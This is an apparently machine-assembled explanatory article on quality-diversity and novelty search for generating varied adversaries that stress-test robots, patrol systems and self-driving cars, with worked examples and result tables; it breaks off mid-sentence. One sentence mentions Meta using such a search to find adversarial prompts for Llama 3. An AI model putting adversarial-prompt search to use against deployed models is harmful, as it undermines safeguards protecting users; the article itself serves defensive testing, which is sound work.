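# Quality-diversity and novelty search for generating varied adversary behaviors

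## How the search for many different adversaries works

Quality-diversity search and novelty search are families of evolutionary algorithms, which make randomly altered copies of candidate solutions, test them, and keep some to copy again. Most evolutionary algorithms look for a single best solution. Novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described in 2008, instead rewards behavior unlike anything the search has produced before and ignores success at the task. Quality-diversity (QD) search, which some researchers call illumination, collects solutions that behave differently from one another, keeping the best it finds of each kind. These collections typically hold a few thousand solutions, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a summary page from the French computing laboratory LORIA.

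Roboticists have used QD search to give a walking robot many gaits, so that if it is damaged it can switch to one that still works. The same search can find different ways to make a machine fail if its solutions are opponents, human inputs or environments, scored by how badly they make the machine perform. According to LORIA, Meta used one of these QD methods to find adversarial prompts for its Llama 3 language model.

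### Why one worst case is not enough

An ordinary optimizer can find failures, but if it is asked for the 25 worst, they may all be the same. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from simulated self-driving cars. The tests used adaptive stress testing, a method that looks for the most likely route to a failure. Two cars drove toward a crosswalk with a pedestrian on either side, and the search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the amount of noise in the cars' sensors. A failure meant that the lead car came within half a meter of a pedestrian or the other car. The search returned 25 failures, the maximum possible. In all 25, the lead car had stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it.

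No change to the car's software would have prevented that kind of failure. Corso and colleagues then added a reward for dissimilarity. They divided each trajectory into a fixed number of segments and averaged the distances between the centers of matching segments. The reward increased with a new failure's distance from those already found. With the same number of iterations, the search now found 4 failures in which the lead car braked too little, 6 in which the second car followed too closely, and 15 of the old kind.

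Fifteen of the 25 failures still involved pedestrians walking up to stationary cars. Variety alone does not determine which failures are worth an engineer's time. To address this, the same team ran a separate experiment that counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a formal set of driving rules.

The single worst case also tends to be implausible. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that helps a person reach for things by guessing the target from joystick movements. The arm will fail if the person steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way, but hardly anyone would do that, and finding this failure takes no search. They wanted to know, for example, how noisy the input can get before the arm fails, so they needed to find failures at many levels of noise.

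### A patrol robot and an intruder

Suppose a firm wants to know how people might get past a robot that patrols its warehouse yard at night. The robot is the *system under test*, the machine whose failures the firm is looking for. The intruder is the *adversary*, which means whatever the search controls to make the system under test fail. An adversary need not be hostile or even a person; for Corso and colleagues, it was two pedestrians and some sensor noise. A *scenario* is one complete test case, including the yard, the light, the intruder's behavior and everything else except the robot's behavior. The robot and the intruder each choose their next action using a *policy*, a rule that is often a neural network. The robot's policy stays fixed while the search keeps changing the numbers that define the intruder's policy. One complete run of a scenario is a *rollout*. Most rollouts happen in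 simulation because a search may need many thousands of them.

The search takes two measurements from the rollouts. The *quality score* is the number it tries to raise. In this example, it is the share of ten rollouts in which the intruder reaches the warehouse door unseen, so a higher score means the robot did worse. The *descriptor* records the kind of intrusion. In this example, it consists of the intruder's average speed and the directness of the path, which is the straight-line distance between the path's two ends divided by the distance walked.

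An intruder with parameters θ has quality *f*(θ) and descriptor *b*(θ). In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) describe the task of a QD search as finding, for every descriptor value *b*, the θ with the highest *f*(θ) among those for which *b*(θ) = *b*.

### Rewarding novelty

Novelty search uses the descriptor and leaves the quality score out. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measure the novelty of a behavior *x* as its mean distance to the *k* nearest behaviors the search has already met, written μ₁ to μₖ:

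$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The neighbors come from the current population and from an *archive*, a permanent store of behaviors that were highly novel when they first appeared.

Suppose the descriptor is the intruder's final position, the archive holds (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2), and *k* is 2. A new intruder ends at (3,0), at distances of 3, 2 and about 3.6 from the three archived positions. Its novelty score is the average of the two smallest distances, 2.5. An intruder that stops at (0.5,0), between two archived positions, scores only 0.5. If 2.5 exceeds a threshold, (3,0) joins the archive. The next intruder to end there scores only 1.0, because its two nearest neighbors are at distances 0 and 2, so repeating a behavior earns a lower score than finding it first.

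Novelty search can find successful behaviors even though it doesn't measure success. Lehman and Stanley argue that this works because of *stepping stones*, solutions of little use in themselves that lead to better or more unusual ones. Rewarding progress toward a goal can steer a search into a dead end, a problem called deception. For example, an intruder rewarded for closeness to a door might get stuck at a fence two meters from it when the open route starts on the far side of the yard. Novelty search would store the walk to the far side because no earlier intruder had gone there. In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than a search rewarded for getting closer.

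Lehman and Stanley argue that such a search will not wander forever, because the task limits how many behaviors are possible. Many different networks will bring an intruder to the same spot, and by this measure they all count as one behavior. The argument holds for small behavior spaces but is weaker for very large ones, where novelty search does not work well. A more basic problem for testers is that the archive fills up with intruders who do unusual things and get caught.

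### MAP-Elites, step by step

QD search brings back the quality score but compares scores only between solutions of the same kind. The reason goes back to Lehman and Stanley. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates it with animals: if all creatures compete on speed alone, butterflies and bacteria must race against bears, and nobody learns what the fastest butterfly looks like. The paper's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simple and very widely used. For the patrol robot, it works as follows.

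1. Cut each descriptor into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a *cell*, and the cells together form the archive, which starts empty.
2. Generate a batch of intruders with random parameters, run each of them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. Where several land in one cell, keep the one with the highest score.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and copy the intruder in it. This intruder is the cell's *elite*, the best found there so far.
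4. Mutate the copy, usually by adding a small random number to each parameter.
5. Run the mutated intruder, and record its quality score and descriptor.
6. Find its cell. Store the newcomer if the cell is empty or if its score beats the elite's, and otherwise throw it away.
7. Go back to step 3 until the budget of rollouts runs out.

For example, three ranges of speed and three of directness make nine cells. The first intruder sprints straight for the door and gets in unseen in 4 rollouts out of 10. Its cell is empty, so it is added to the archive with a score of 0.4. A mutated copy also sprints straight for the door, but it sets off at a better moment and scores 0.7, so it replaces the first. A third intruder creeps along a winding path and scores 0.3, and the archive keeps it because the slow, winding cell is empty. A fourth also creeps along a winding path but scores 0.2, so the search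 discards it.

| | Winding | Fairly direct | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.3 | empty | empty |
| **Medium** | empty | empty | empty |
| **Fast** | empty | empty | 0.7 |

The creeping intruder is less than half as successful as the sprinter, so an optimizer that keeps only the highest scorer would have dropped it. This search keeps both because it doesn't compare them with each other. The firm can now investigate two possible faults. The sprinter may be exploiting gaps in the patrol schedule, and the creeper may be exploiting a motion detector that ignores slow movement. Fixing one of these faults would leave the other in place.

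Two numbers describe the state of an archive. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a solution, here 2/9. The *QD-score* is the sum of the elites' quality scores, here 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, who trace the measure to *Quality Diversity* (2016), write it as

$$\text{QD-score}=\sum_{c}\max\{f(\theta): b(\theta)\in c\}$$

where *c* runs over the filled cells. It rises when the search fills a new cell and when it improves an old one, provided that quality scores are never negative. The sum hides how the quality is spread, though, since ten feeble intruders at 0.1 would also add up to 1.0. Both numbers depend on the grid as well. Had the firm cut each descriptor into ten ranges, the same two elites would amount to a coverage of 2 percent. For this reason Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal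 Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, declined to use either measure to compare archives with different descriptors. They changed the test conditions instead, for example by blocking all but one path through a maze, and checked whether some stored solution still worked.

Mouret and Clune write that a cell may stay empty either because no solution with that combination of properties exists or because one exists and the search missed it. Seven empty cells therefore do not show that the robot can handle seven kinds of intruder. A filled cell with a score of 0 would be better evidence, because it would mean that an intruder of the right kind tried ten times and failed.

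MAP-Elites has two advantages for the firm over running an optimizer nine times, once per cell. The first is that it wastes less. As Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out, an optimizer told to find slow, winding intruders has to throw away every fast one it finds, while MAP-Elites files it in another cell. The second is that elites serve as stepping stones for each other. Mouret and Clune studied this with a test problem in which small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most elites had a parent from the same region of the grid, but the full ancestries of the four elites they traced often ran through many distant regions, so a good solution could descend from very different ones. Fontaine and Nikolaidis cite earlier work in which variants of MAP-Elites beat separate optimizations for each cell on the same total budget.

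### Random sampling and CMA-ES as comparisons

To test whether a QD search works better than simpler methods, experimenters give each method the same number of evaluations. They sort every solution each simpler method tried into the grid used by the QD search, keep the best one in each cell, and compare the resulting archives.

Random sampling draws each scenario's parameters without using the results of earlier draws. The samples spread evenly over the parameters, but their descriptors can be very lopsided. Suppose an intruder's path has five waypoints, each shifted sideways from the straight line by a random amount of up to five meters. For a nearly straight path, all five must fall within half a meter of the line. Each waypoint has a one in ten chance of doing so, and all five together have a chance of one in 100,000, so a few thousand random intruders will probably leave the "direct"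 column empty. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this mismatch distortion. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives the example of objects placed at random on a table, whose average distance from each other is nearly always close to the same middling value. MAP-Elites gets around the problem by keeping the straightest path so far and mutating it, which occasionally produces a straighter one.

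CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a standard optimizer for problems in which the only information is a score. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters and ranks them. It then shifts the distribution toward the better candidates and stretches it in the directions that improved the score, so the next batch explores further that way. In the warehouse yard, it would probably settle on the sprinter and raise the 0.7 as far as possible. Testers can use it as a comparison to see whether searching only for the worst case would have found the other failures along the way.

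Mouret and Clune ran such a comparison on the retina problem, with 20 runs of each method. MAP-Elites outperformed random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and an earlier QD method in both coverage and solution quality. It even found better single solutions than the evolutionary algorithm, which optimized only for those. They suspect this is because the problem is deceptive, meaning that selecting for immediate improvement can lead away from the best solutions. Random sampling came second in coverage, ahead of the evolutionary algorithm, which concentrated on a few good solutions. Mouret and Clune labeled the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all its experiments, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

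CMA-ES also turns up inside QD search. MAP-Elites mutates blindly, as if every direction were equally promising. A variant called CMA-ME lets CMA-ES choose the direction, but ranks candidates by how much they would improve the archive:

$$\Delta=f(\theta)-f_A(\theta)$$

Nikolaidis defines *f*_A as the score of the elite already in the candidate's cell, or 0 if the cell is empty. In the grid above, a sprinter who scores 0.8 improves the archive by 0.1, and a medium-paced intruder who scores 0.25 in an empty cell improves it by 0.25. The medium-paced intruder therefore ranks higher despite its lower score, and the search moves toward it.

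This can make the search leave a cell too soon. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell whose best possible score is 100 and whose elite has 90. Reaching 100 would count as an improvement of only 10, so the search goes elsewhere. A successor, CMA-MAE, subtracts from each score a threshold that starts low and rises slowly. If the threshold starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way toward each new score, the 90 raises it to 9, and a later score of 100 still counts as an improvement of 91. A step size of 1 instead of a tenth reproduces CMA-ME, and a step size of 0 gives an ordinary optimizer that uses only the score.

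### The cost of adding descriptors

A QD search distinguishes solutions only by what its descriptors measure. If they measure only movement, an intruder in black and an intruder in a reflective vest who move alike share a cell, and the archive keeps only one of them. Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, warns that the choice of descriptor completely changes the types of solution the search produces. The firm will therefore want more descriptors, such as clothing, lighting and distance from the walls, but each one multiplies the number of cells. With three ranges per descriptor, two descriptors make 9 cells, five make 243 and ten make 59,049.

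Vassiliades and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated robot in a maze, using its position at successive moments as the descriptors and 200,000 evaluations per run. They also tried a remedy that fixes the number of cells in advance, at 5,000 for the maze. Before the search begins, the method scatters one point per cell at random over the descriptor space, along with a much larger number of samples. It assigns each sample to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its samples, and repeats these two steps until the points are well spread. Each point's cell, called a centroidal Voronoi cell, is the region closer to that point than to any other. MAP-Elites then runs as usual, except that it finds a solution's cell by looking for the nearest point.

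| Descriptor values | Cells in the grid | Grid cells filled | Voronoi cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | n/a | 36% |

The percentages understate how many solutions the grid held. Half a percent of a million cells is about 5,200 solutions, more than the roughly 3,600 the grid held with two descriptor values and the 2,000 in the Voronoi archive with 20. The grid's main weakness is that its solutions are so thinly scattered that few ever compete for a cell, so poor elites stay in place. This did little harm in the maze, where both versions found good routes with every descriptor they could handle. The harm was greater on a simulated six-legged robot, where the grid's fastest gait reached 0.21 meters per second with 12 descriptor values, against 0.45 from the Voronoi cells, and 0.16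 against 0.44 with 24. A plain grid is enough for a handful of descriptor values. With six, the two were level on speed, and the grid, which had more cells there, kept a larger share of gaits that still worked after the robot lost a leg.

The Voronoi version requires someone to sample realistic behaviors beforehand. Otherwise, most of the cells will stand for impossible behaviors, such as a robot jumping across the maze in one step. Cully adds that the samples can also narrow the search: if they all show a robot moving forward, the search will not discover how to move backward. Strictly, a backward gait would still go into the nearest cell, but it would have to outscore the forward gaits there to stay. This is a problem when testing against adversaries, because the tactics that matter most may be ones nobody thought to sample.

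If the number of cells is fixed, adding dimensions also makes each cell wider. When 10,000 equal cells divide a square, each spans a hundredth of its width. In ten dimensions, each spans about 40 percent of every dimension's range. A small mutation then rarely moves a solution out of its parent's cell, as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis explain, so the search stops finding new stepping stones. Tjanaka and colleagues observed this in CMA-MAE on a ten-dimensional benchmark with 10,000 cells. By the end, each batch of 540 candidates fell into only about 30 different cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) still lists searching within large, high-dimensional cells as a persistent problem for grid-based methods.

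Two recent proposals make the search less dependent on discrete cells. Tjanaka and colleagues replace CMA-MAE's table of thresholds with a neural network, so that two candidates in the same cell can get different credit. Their method beat CMA-MAE on standard benchmarks and on collections of images. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis remove the cells from the search and treat each solution as a lamp that lights the behavior space around it, with better solutions shining more brightly. However, their algorithm requires information about how quality and descriptor change with each parameter, which Nikolaidis notes a simulator with interacting agents usually cannot supply. The first proposal therefore looks more usable for finding adversaries, although its published tests did not include searching for failures.

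Most researchers design their descriptors by hand and use fewer than ten, but a few descriptors can instead be learned from data. Cully trained a network to compress a robot's sensor readings into a two-number descriptor, retraining the network as the archive grew. Later work on simulated battles learned descriptors from video. With learned descriptors, the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which differences will matter, but the resulting cells are harder to interpret. An engineer can use a label like "slow and winding" to decide where to look for the fault, whereas a pair of coordinates from a network is little help until someone watches the rollouts and works out what each region of the archive contains.

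## Novelty search in mazes and predator-prey contests

Novelty search grew out of artificial life, a field in which researchers simulate worlds where they hope evolution will keep producing new forms, as it has on Earth. The simulated creatures have no goal beyond surviving and reproducing. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, linked such open-ended evolution to the hardest problems in machine learning, where searches with a fixed goal often get stuck. They argued that a program could reward new behavior directly, without simulating a whole ecosystem.

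Some biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould, have argued that natural selection does not explain why some lineages become more complex, and that strong selection can even prevent greater complexity by eliminating every departure from what already works. This gave some support to Lehman and Stanley's suspicion that the scores used in evolutionary computing had the same effect.

This is the problem of deception, as with the intruder stuck at the fence. Lehman and Stanley also give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart, the obvious way to free them, tightens the trap. To escape, a person must first push them together, but a search that scored each attempt by the distance between the fingers would discard that step. Other researchers had tried to avoid deception by protecting unusual candidates from competition, or by training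 in stages of increasing difficulty. Lehman and Stanley objected that a misleading score still guides the search in the end even if some candidates are protected, and that whoever designs the stages must already know most of the route to the solution.

### The hard maze

To test the idea, Lehman and Stanley used a simulated robot that had to drive from a starting point to a goal within a fixed time. Six rangefinders measured its distance from the walls, and four other sensors indicated the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and thrust. The search altered this network to find a version that could drive to the goal by itself, rather than planning a route on a map.

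Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two mazes, both with dead ends that stop close to the goal. In the hard maze, a search has to pass through much worse fitness scores before it finds the way through. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three rewards. The fitness score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. The novelty score measured how much the robot's final position differed from those of other robots. As a control, the third version gave every robot a random score. Each version had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations, and a robot succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal.

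| Reward | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random. (The paper reports 3 successes for closeness in one passage and 4 in a later one, but the difference doesn't affect this conclusion.) When closeness was rewarded, the robots' final positions clustered in the dead ends. Under novelty search, they spread through the whole maze, and a successful run took about 35,000 evaluations on average. Both methods always succeeded in the medium maze, but novelty search needed only a third as many evaluations.

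Lehman and Stanley found the same result outside mazes when they evolved controllers for a two-legged robot. The first controllers make the robot fall over. Selecting for distance rewards falling as far forward as possible, while novelty search rewards falling in a new way. Once novelty search has found a few ways to fall, the robot has to stay up to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 meters on average, compared with 2.9 meters for those selected for distance.

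For finding adversaries, the variations on the hard maze are more informative than the main result. In one, the descriptor recorded the robot's position 200 times during the run, so it held 400 numbers instead of 2. Novelty search still solved the maze with no significant loss of speed, so a long descriptor does not by itself make the search fail. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to their algorithm, which tries simple networks before complicated ones and so produces orderly routes before chaotic ones.

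Another variation used the fitness score as the descriptor, so two robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical even if they were in different parts of the maze. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because the descriptor did not distinguish stepping stones from dead ends.

After two of the outer walls were removed, novelty search solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100, because a robot could drive off into the empty space outside, where every new spot counted as novel. Learning to avoid walls scored no higher for novelty than wandering away in a slightly different direction. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving the maze in 2 runs out of 100.

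### Competing only with similar creatures

Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution after finding it. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) addressed this problem using simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolved together. Earlier systems of this kind nearly always ended each run with a single body plan, the one easiest to get moving. The paper's novelty score compared creatures by height, mass and number of active joints. Novelty search alone produced a wide range of bodies, but none could get anywhere, since an unusual body is no more likely to walk than an ordinary one.

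The obvious remedy is to reward distance traveled as well, but then the search spends most of its effort on the bodies best suited to travel. So Lehman and Stanley replaced the distance with a count. Each creature *x* scored one point for every creature it outperformed among the 15 closest to it in body shape, written μ₁ to μ₁₅:

$$L(x)=\#\{\,i\le 15 : f(\mu_i)<f(x)\,\}$$

The same count would work for the intruders in the warehouse yard. A creeping intruder who gets in on 3 rollouts out of 10 might beat 14 of the 15 intruders most like it, while a sprinter who gets in on 5 out of 10 might beat only 4 of the 15 most like it. Local competition would then rank the creeper higher, even though the sprinter gets in more often. The creature search kept novelty and the local score as separate objectives, so one creature could replace another only if it was at least as good on every objective and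 better on at least one.

Lehman and Stanley compared four versions over 15 runs each: fitness alone, novelty alone, novelty with ordinary competition, and novelty with local competition. Novelty with ordinary competition produced the creatures that traveled farthest. Novelty with local competition produced creatures that traveled no farther than those from fitness alone, but it covered the range of bodies as well as novelty alone did and found better performers for each kind of body than any other version. A typical run ended with worm-like creatures, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers in the same population.

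Novelty search with local competition was the first step to quality-diversity (QD) search. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) calls local competition the core mechanism that distinguishes QD from other evolutionary algorithms. MAP-Elites also uses local competition, but within a grid cell instead of among 15 neighbors. The two methods differ mainly in their archives. Novelty search with local competition uses an unstructured archive that grows during the search, whereas MAP-Elites fixes its cells in advance (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). A tester who uses the growing archive doesn't have to guess the range of possible behaviors beforehand, but has no empty cells to show where the search found nothing.

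### Predators and prey

Unlike a maze, an opponent responds to the robot. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, tried novelty search on two populations that evolve against each other. Researchers hope such coevolution will start an arms race, in which each side's improvements force the other to improve, but in practice the two sides often cycle through the same few strategies.

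The contest took place in a simulated arena 75 centimeters square. The predator had to touch the prey within 100 seconds, and they had the same top speed. Both could sense walls and each other at close range, and the predator could also see the prey from any distance within a 40-degree field of view. A predator's fitness was the share of trials in which it caught the prey, and a prey's fitness was the share in which it escaped. The descriptor consisted of the length of the trial, the average distance between the two animals, the animal's average speed, and its average distance from the nearest wall.

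Gomes and colleagues compared ordinary coevolution, which selects both sides by fitness, with three alternatives:

- **Novelty for both sides.** Fitness plays no part in selection.
- **Novelty for one side.** The other side still evolves by fitness. They tried this both ways round.
- **Novelty above a threshold.** An animal whose fitness is below its population's median scores zero, and the rest score by novelty alone.

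They ran each version 30 times, then entered the best animals from every version in one tournament. To measure variety, they divided the behavior space into 625 regions and calculated how evenly each run covered them. The variety figures below count only regions where some animal did reasonably well, either catching at least 80 percent of prey or escaping at least 30 percent of predators.

| How evolution selected the animals | Best predator | Best prey | Variety of good predators | Variety of good prey |
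|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for both | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Novelty for both | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Novelty for predators only | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Novelty for prey only | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Novelty above a threshold | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Novelty alone fell short most clearly with the prey. When neither side was selected for fitness, the best prey escaped 37 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under ordinary coevolution. This version covered more of the whole behavior space than any other, but much of that was poor play. The threshold fixed most of this. With it, the best prey escaped 48 percent of the time, and the good predators were more varied than in any other version.

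The predators' tactics show the value of the extra variety more clearly. Gomes and colleagues identified four kinds of successful predator. One drives around at full speed until it sees the prey, then chases it. Another backs away in a curve, stops when it sees the prey, turns to face it and waits for it to approach. A third parks against a wall facing the center and ambushes whatever passes. The last stays near its starting point, keeps turning toward the prey while edging backward, and rushes when the prey is near. The four were about equally successful, but 23 of the 30 fitness-only runs settled on the chaser, and only one explored the last two kinds at all. If the prey were a machine under test, an engineer who relied on fitness would probably have concluded that the threat was pursuit and never seen an ambush.

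Predators and prey evolved by novelty search did better when their opponents were evolved for fitness. Gomes and colleagues think the stronger opponents pushed them to play better. The descriptor may also have helped because it included the length of the trial. A trial ends when the predator catches the prey, so novelty in trial length was partly novelty in success. It is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to testing a robot, because the robot usually stays the same throughout the search.

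### Is novelty enough to find adversaries?

Novelty alone does not reward an opponent for doing harm. The maze with missing walls shows this problem most clearly. If the warehouse yard opens onto a field and the descriptor is the intruder's final position, novelty search can use its whole budget finding new places to stand in the field. A tester who works on open ground, at sea or in the air has few barriers to keep the search on relevant behaviors.

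Novelty in the test setup may also fail to produce novel behavior. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a program that arranges obstacles to make drones fail. The program produced the most varied obstacle layouts of the tools compared on all three missions, but varied layouts did not reliably lead to varied flight paths. A descriptor should therefore measure what happened in the rollout, not only how the tester set it up.

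*FATE-VLA* (2026) tested robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Choosing each test to be unlike the earlier ones gave a failure rate within 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points of random sampling, except on models that already failed about as often as they could. This is limited evidence against novelty search, because the method spreads tests out but does not breed new tests from unusual ones, so it cannot use them as stepping stones. Researchers still include diversity-only searches in their comparisons, such as a variant of GAME, a method that evolves both sides of a simulated battle.

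Searching for failures without rewarding novelty can waste nearly the whole search budget. In *DreamTest* (2026), an evolutionary search for failures of a small simulated self-driving car found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact replays. Nearly all the new failures belonged to a single behavior cluster.

Nobody seems to have compared novelty search directly with MAP-Elites at finding failures. The closest recent evidence is again from mazes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, ran both on six deceptive maze tasks, ten times each. Novelty search found a way to the target in 30 of the 60 runs, MAP-Elites in 7 and CMA-ME in 6. (Their own method, which runs two related searches side by side, passes useful finds between them and pushes them toward different solutions, succeeded in 59.)

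MAP-Elites may still be useful to a tester despite these figures, because its quality score in this experiment was the robot's distance from the target, which misleads a search in a deceptive maze. Novelty search also used CMA-ES to guide its mutations, but that probably doesn't explain its advantage, since CMA-ME used CMA-ES too and did no better than MAP-Elites. The comparison shows that adding a quality score can hurt if the score is deceptive, as closeness to the door was in the yard with the fence. The share of rollouts in which the intruder gets in is a safer score, but it gives no guidance while every intruder still scores zero. During that stage MAP-Elites works much like novelty search, because it keeps any intruder that lands in an empty cell.

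So the usual reply to the case against novelty is to restrict it or combine it with quality. The simplest combination, which Liu and colleagues use for tasks that have a goal, is a weighted sum of the quality score *f* and the novelty score ρ, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$F(x)=w\,f(x)+(1-w)\,\rho(x)$$

The weight is hard to choose, since novelty might be in meters and quality in successful break-ins, and the right balance changes as the search goes on. Liu and colleagues adjust it during the run. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid needing one by scoring each solution on its average distance in behavior from the *k* nearest solutions with higher quality, and they always keep a solution that no other beats. With *k* set to 1, a sprinter who succeeds half the time scores near zero if a slightly better sprinter behaves nearly the same way, but a creeper who succeeds less often scores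 much higher because every better intruder behaves very differently.

This method beat MAP-Elites on two of three simulated walking tasks and matched it on the third. It also beat MAP-Elites in a maze where the descriptor was the robot's position at several points along its route, regardless of how many points were used. These tests measured coverage and QD-score rather than whether a robot reached a goal, so they don't conflict with the results from Liu and colleagues. One weakness for testers is that the formula still gives a high score to an intruder who never gets in, if it behaves unlike all those who do.

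A threshold like the one in the predator-prey study would close that gap, but it could also discard harmless behaviors that are stepping stones to harmful ones. The first intruder to walk to the far side of the yard doesn't get in either, and a search that rejects every failed intruder will never build on that walk. Gomes and colleagues set their threshold at the population's median, so it was low at first and rose as the animals improved. They also tried cutting off the bottom quarter or the bottom three quarters, and both did worse.

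## Finding failures of a robot arm that shares control with a person

Counting break-ins gives a search no guidance until the first intruder gets in. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a more informative score, the time a joystick-controlled robot arm took to reach the bottle its user wanted. The arm guesses which bottle on the table that is and helps the user reach it. The search could therefore distinguish slow successes from quick ones and build on the slow ones until the arm failed altogether.

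### How the arm guesses

A joystick controls only a few of an arm's movements at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. Many assistive systems try to predict the user's goal and take over part of the work once confidence in the prediction is high enough. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested such a system in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, with people who used an arm to pick up bites of food. On average, the system helped for only 31 percent of the time and took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence it needed to start.

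The alternative, hindsight optimization, helps while it is still unsure of the person's goal. It gives each goal a probability, updates the probabilities from the joystick movements, and picks the movement that most reduces the expected remaining cost across all the goals. If the two most likely bottles are both on the left, the arm moves left. In both joystick experiments, people reached their goals faster and with less steering than under the older approach.

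Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose this algorithm because it was widely used and had worked reliably for them in many environments. It is also hard to test in parts, because its guess determines how the arm moves. An engineer who checked the guessing and the movement separately could miss a failure that depends on both.

### What the search could change

In each scenario, two or three bottles stood within the arm's reach on a 25-by-20-centimeter area of the table. The simulated user wanted one of them and steered toward it through five waypoints on a straight line from the robot's hand. The search chose the bottles' positions and shifted each waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimeters, so a scenario with two bottles was described by nine numbers. The simulated user pushed the joystick harder when the next waypoint was farther away. This was based on pilot studies, in which real users pushed hard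 to correct the arm and eased off when the robot took over. A run ended when the hand reached the right bottle or after 10 seconds, so the highest possible score was 10.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used three descriptors. The first is the distance between the wanted bottle, at position *g*_H, and the nearest other bottle, at *g*_N:

$$b_1=\lVert g_H-g_N\rVert$$

The second measures how far the user strays from the straight path, where *d*₁ to *d*₅ are the five sideways shifts:

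$$b_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i^2}$$

The third estimates how rational the user looks to an observer who sees only the joystick movements. It assumes that a user at position *x* who wants the bottle at *g*_H makes the movement *u* with a probability that falls as the movement becomes more wasteful:

$$P(u\mid x,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\left(\lVert u\rVert+\lVert x+u-g_H\rVert\right)}$$

The number β measures the user's rationality. Suppose the hand is 10 centimeters from the bottle. Moving 1 centimeter straight toward the bottle leaves a distance of 9 centimeters, and moving 1 centimeter straight away leaves 11. If distances are in meters and β is 100, the first movement is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. If β is 0, the two are equally likely. The descriptor *b*₃ is the value of β, between 0 and 1,000, that best explains the user's movements at the start and at the five waypoints.

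They built three archives from these descriptors and filled each one separately using MAP-Elites, random sampling and CMA-ES. They ran five trials of 10,000 scenarios for each combination of archive and search method, or 450,000 scenarios in all. With 100 scenarios running in parallel, one trial took about 20 minutes.

### Why random users all look alike

MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score in all three archives. The table gives the average coverage over the five trials, with the average QD-score in brackets.

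| Descriptors | MAP-Elites | Random sampling | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 62.8% (10,128) | 22.3% (3,464) | 24.8% (4,540) |
| Distance and path deviation, two bottles | 63.0% (11,216) | 48.4% (7,782) | 38.9% (7,422) |
| Distance and path deviation, three bottles | 57.4% (11,204) | 41.9% (7,586) | 34.5% (7,265) |

As expected of an optimizer, CMA-ES found slightly more severe failures on average, but they came from far fewer kinds of situation. In the middle row, dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average time of about 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random sampling.

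Random sampling suffered from the distortion described earlier, in which evenly spread inputs produce unevenly spread behavior. The path deviation shows how strong the effect is. Each shift is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05 meters, so its square averages 0.05²/3, and a typical user deviates by

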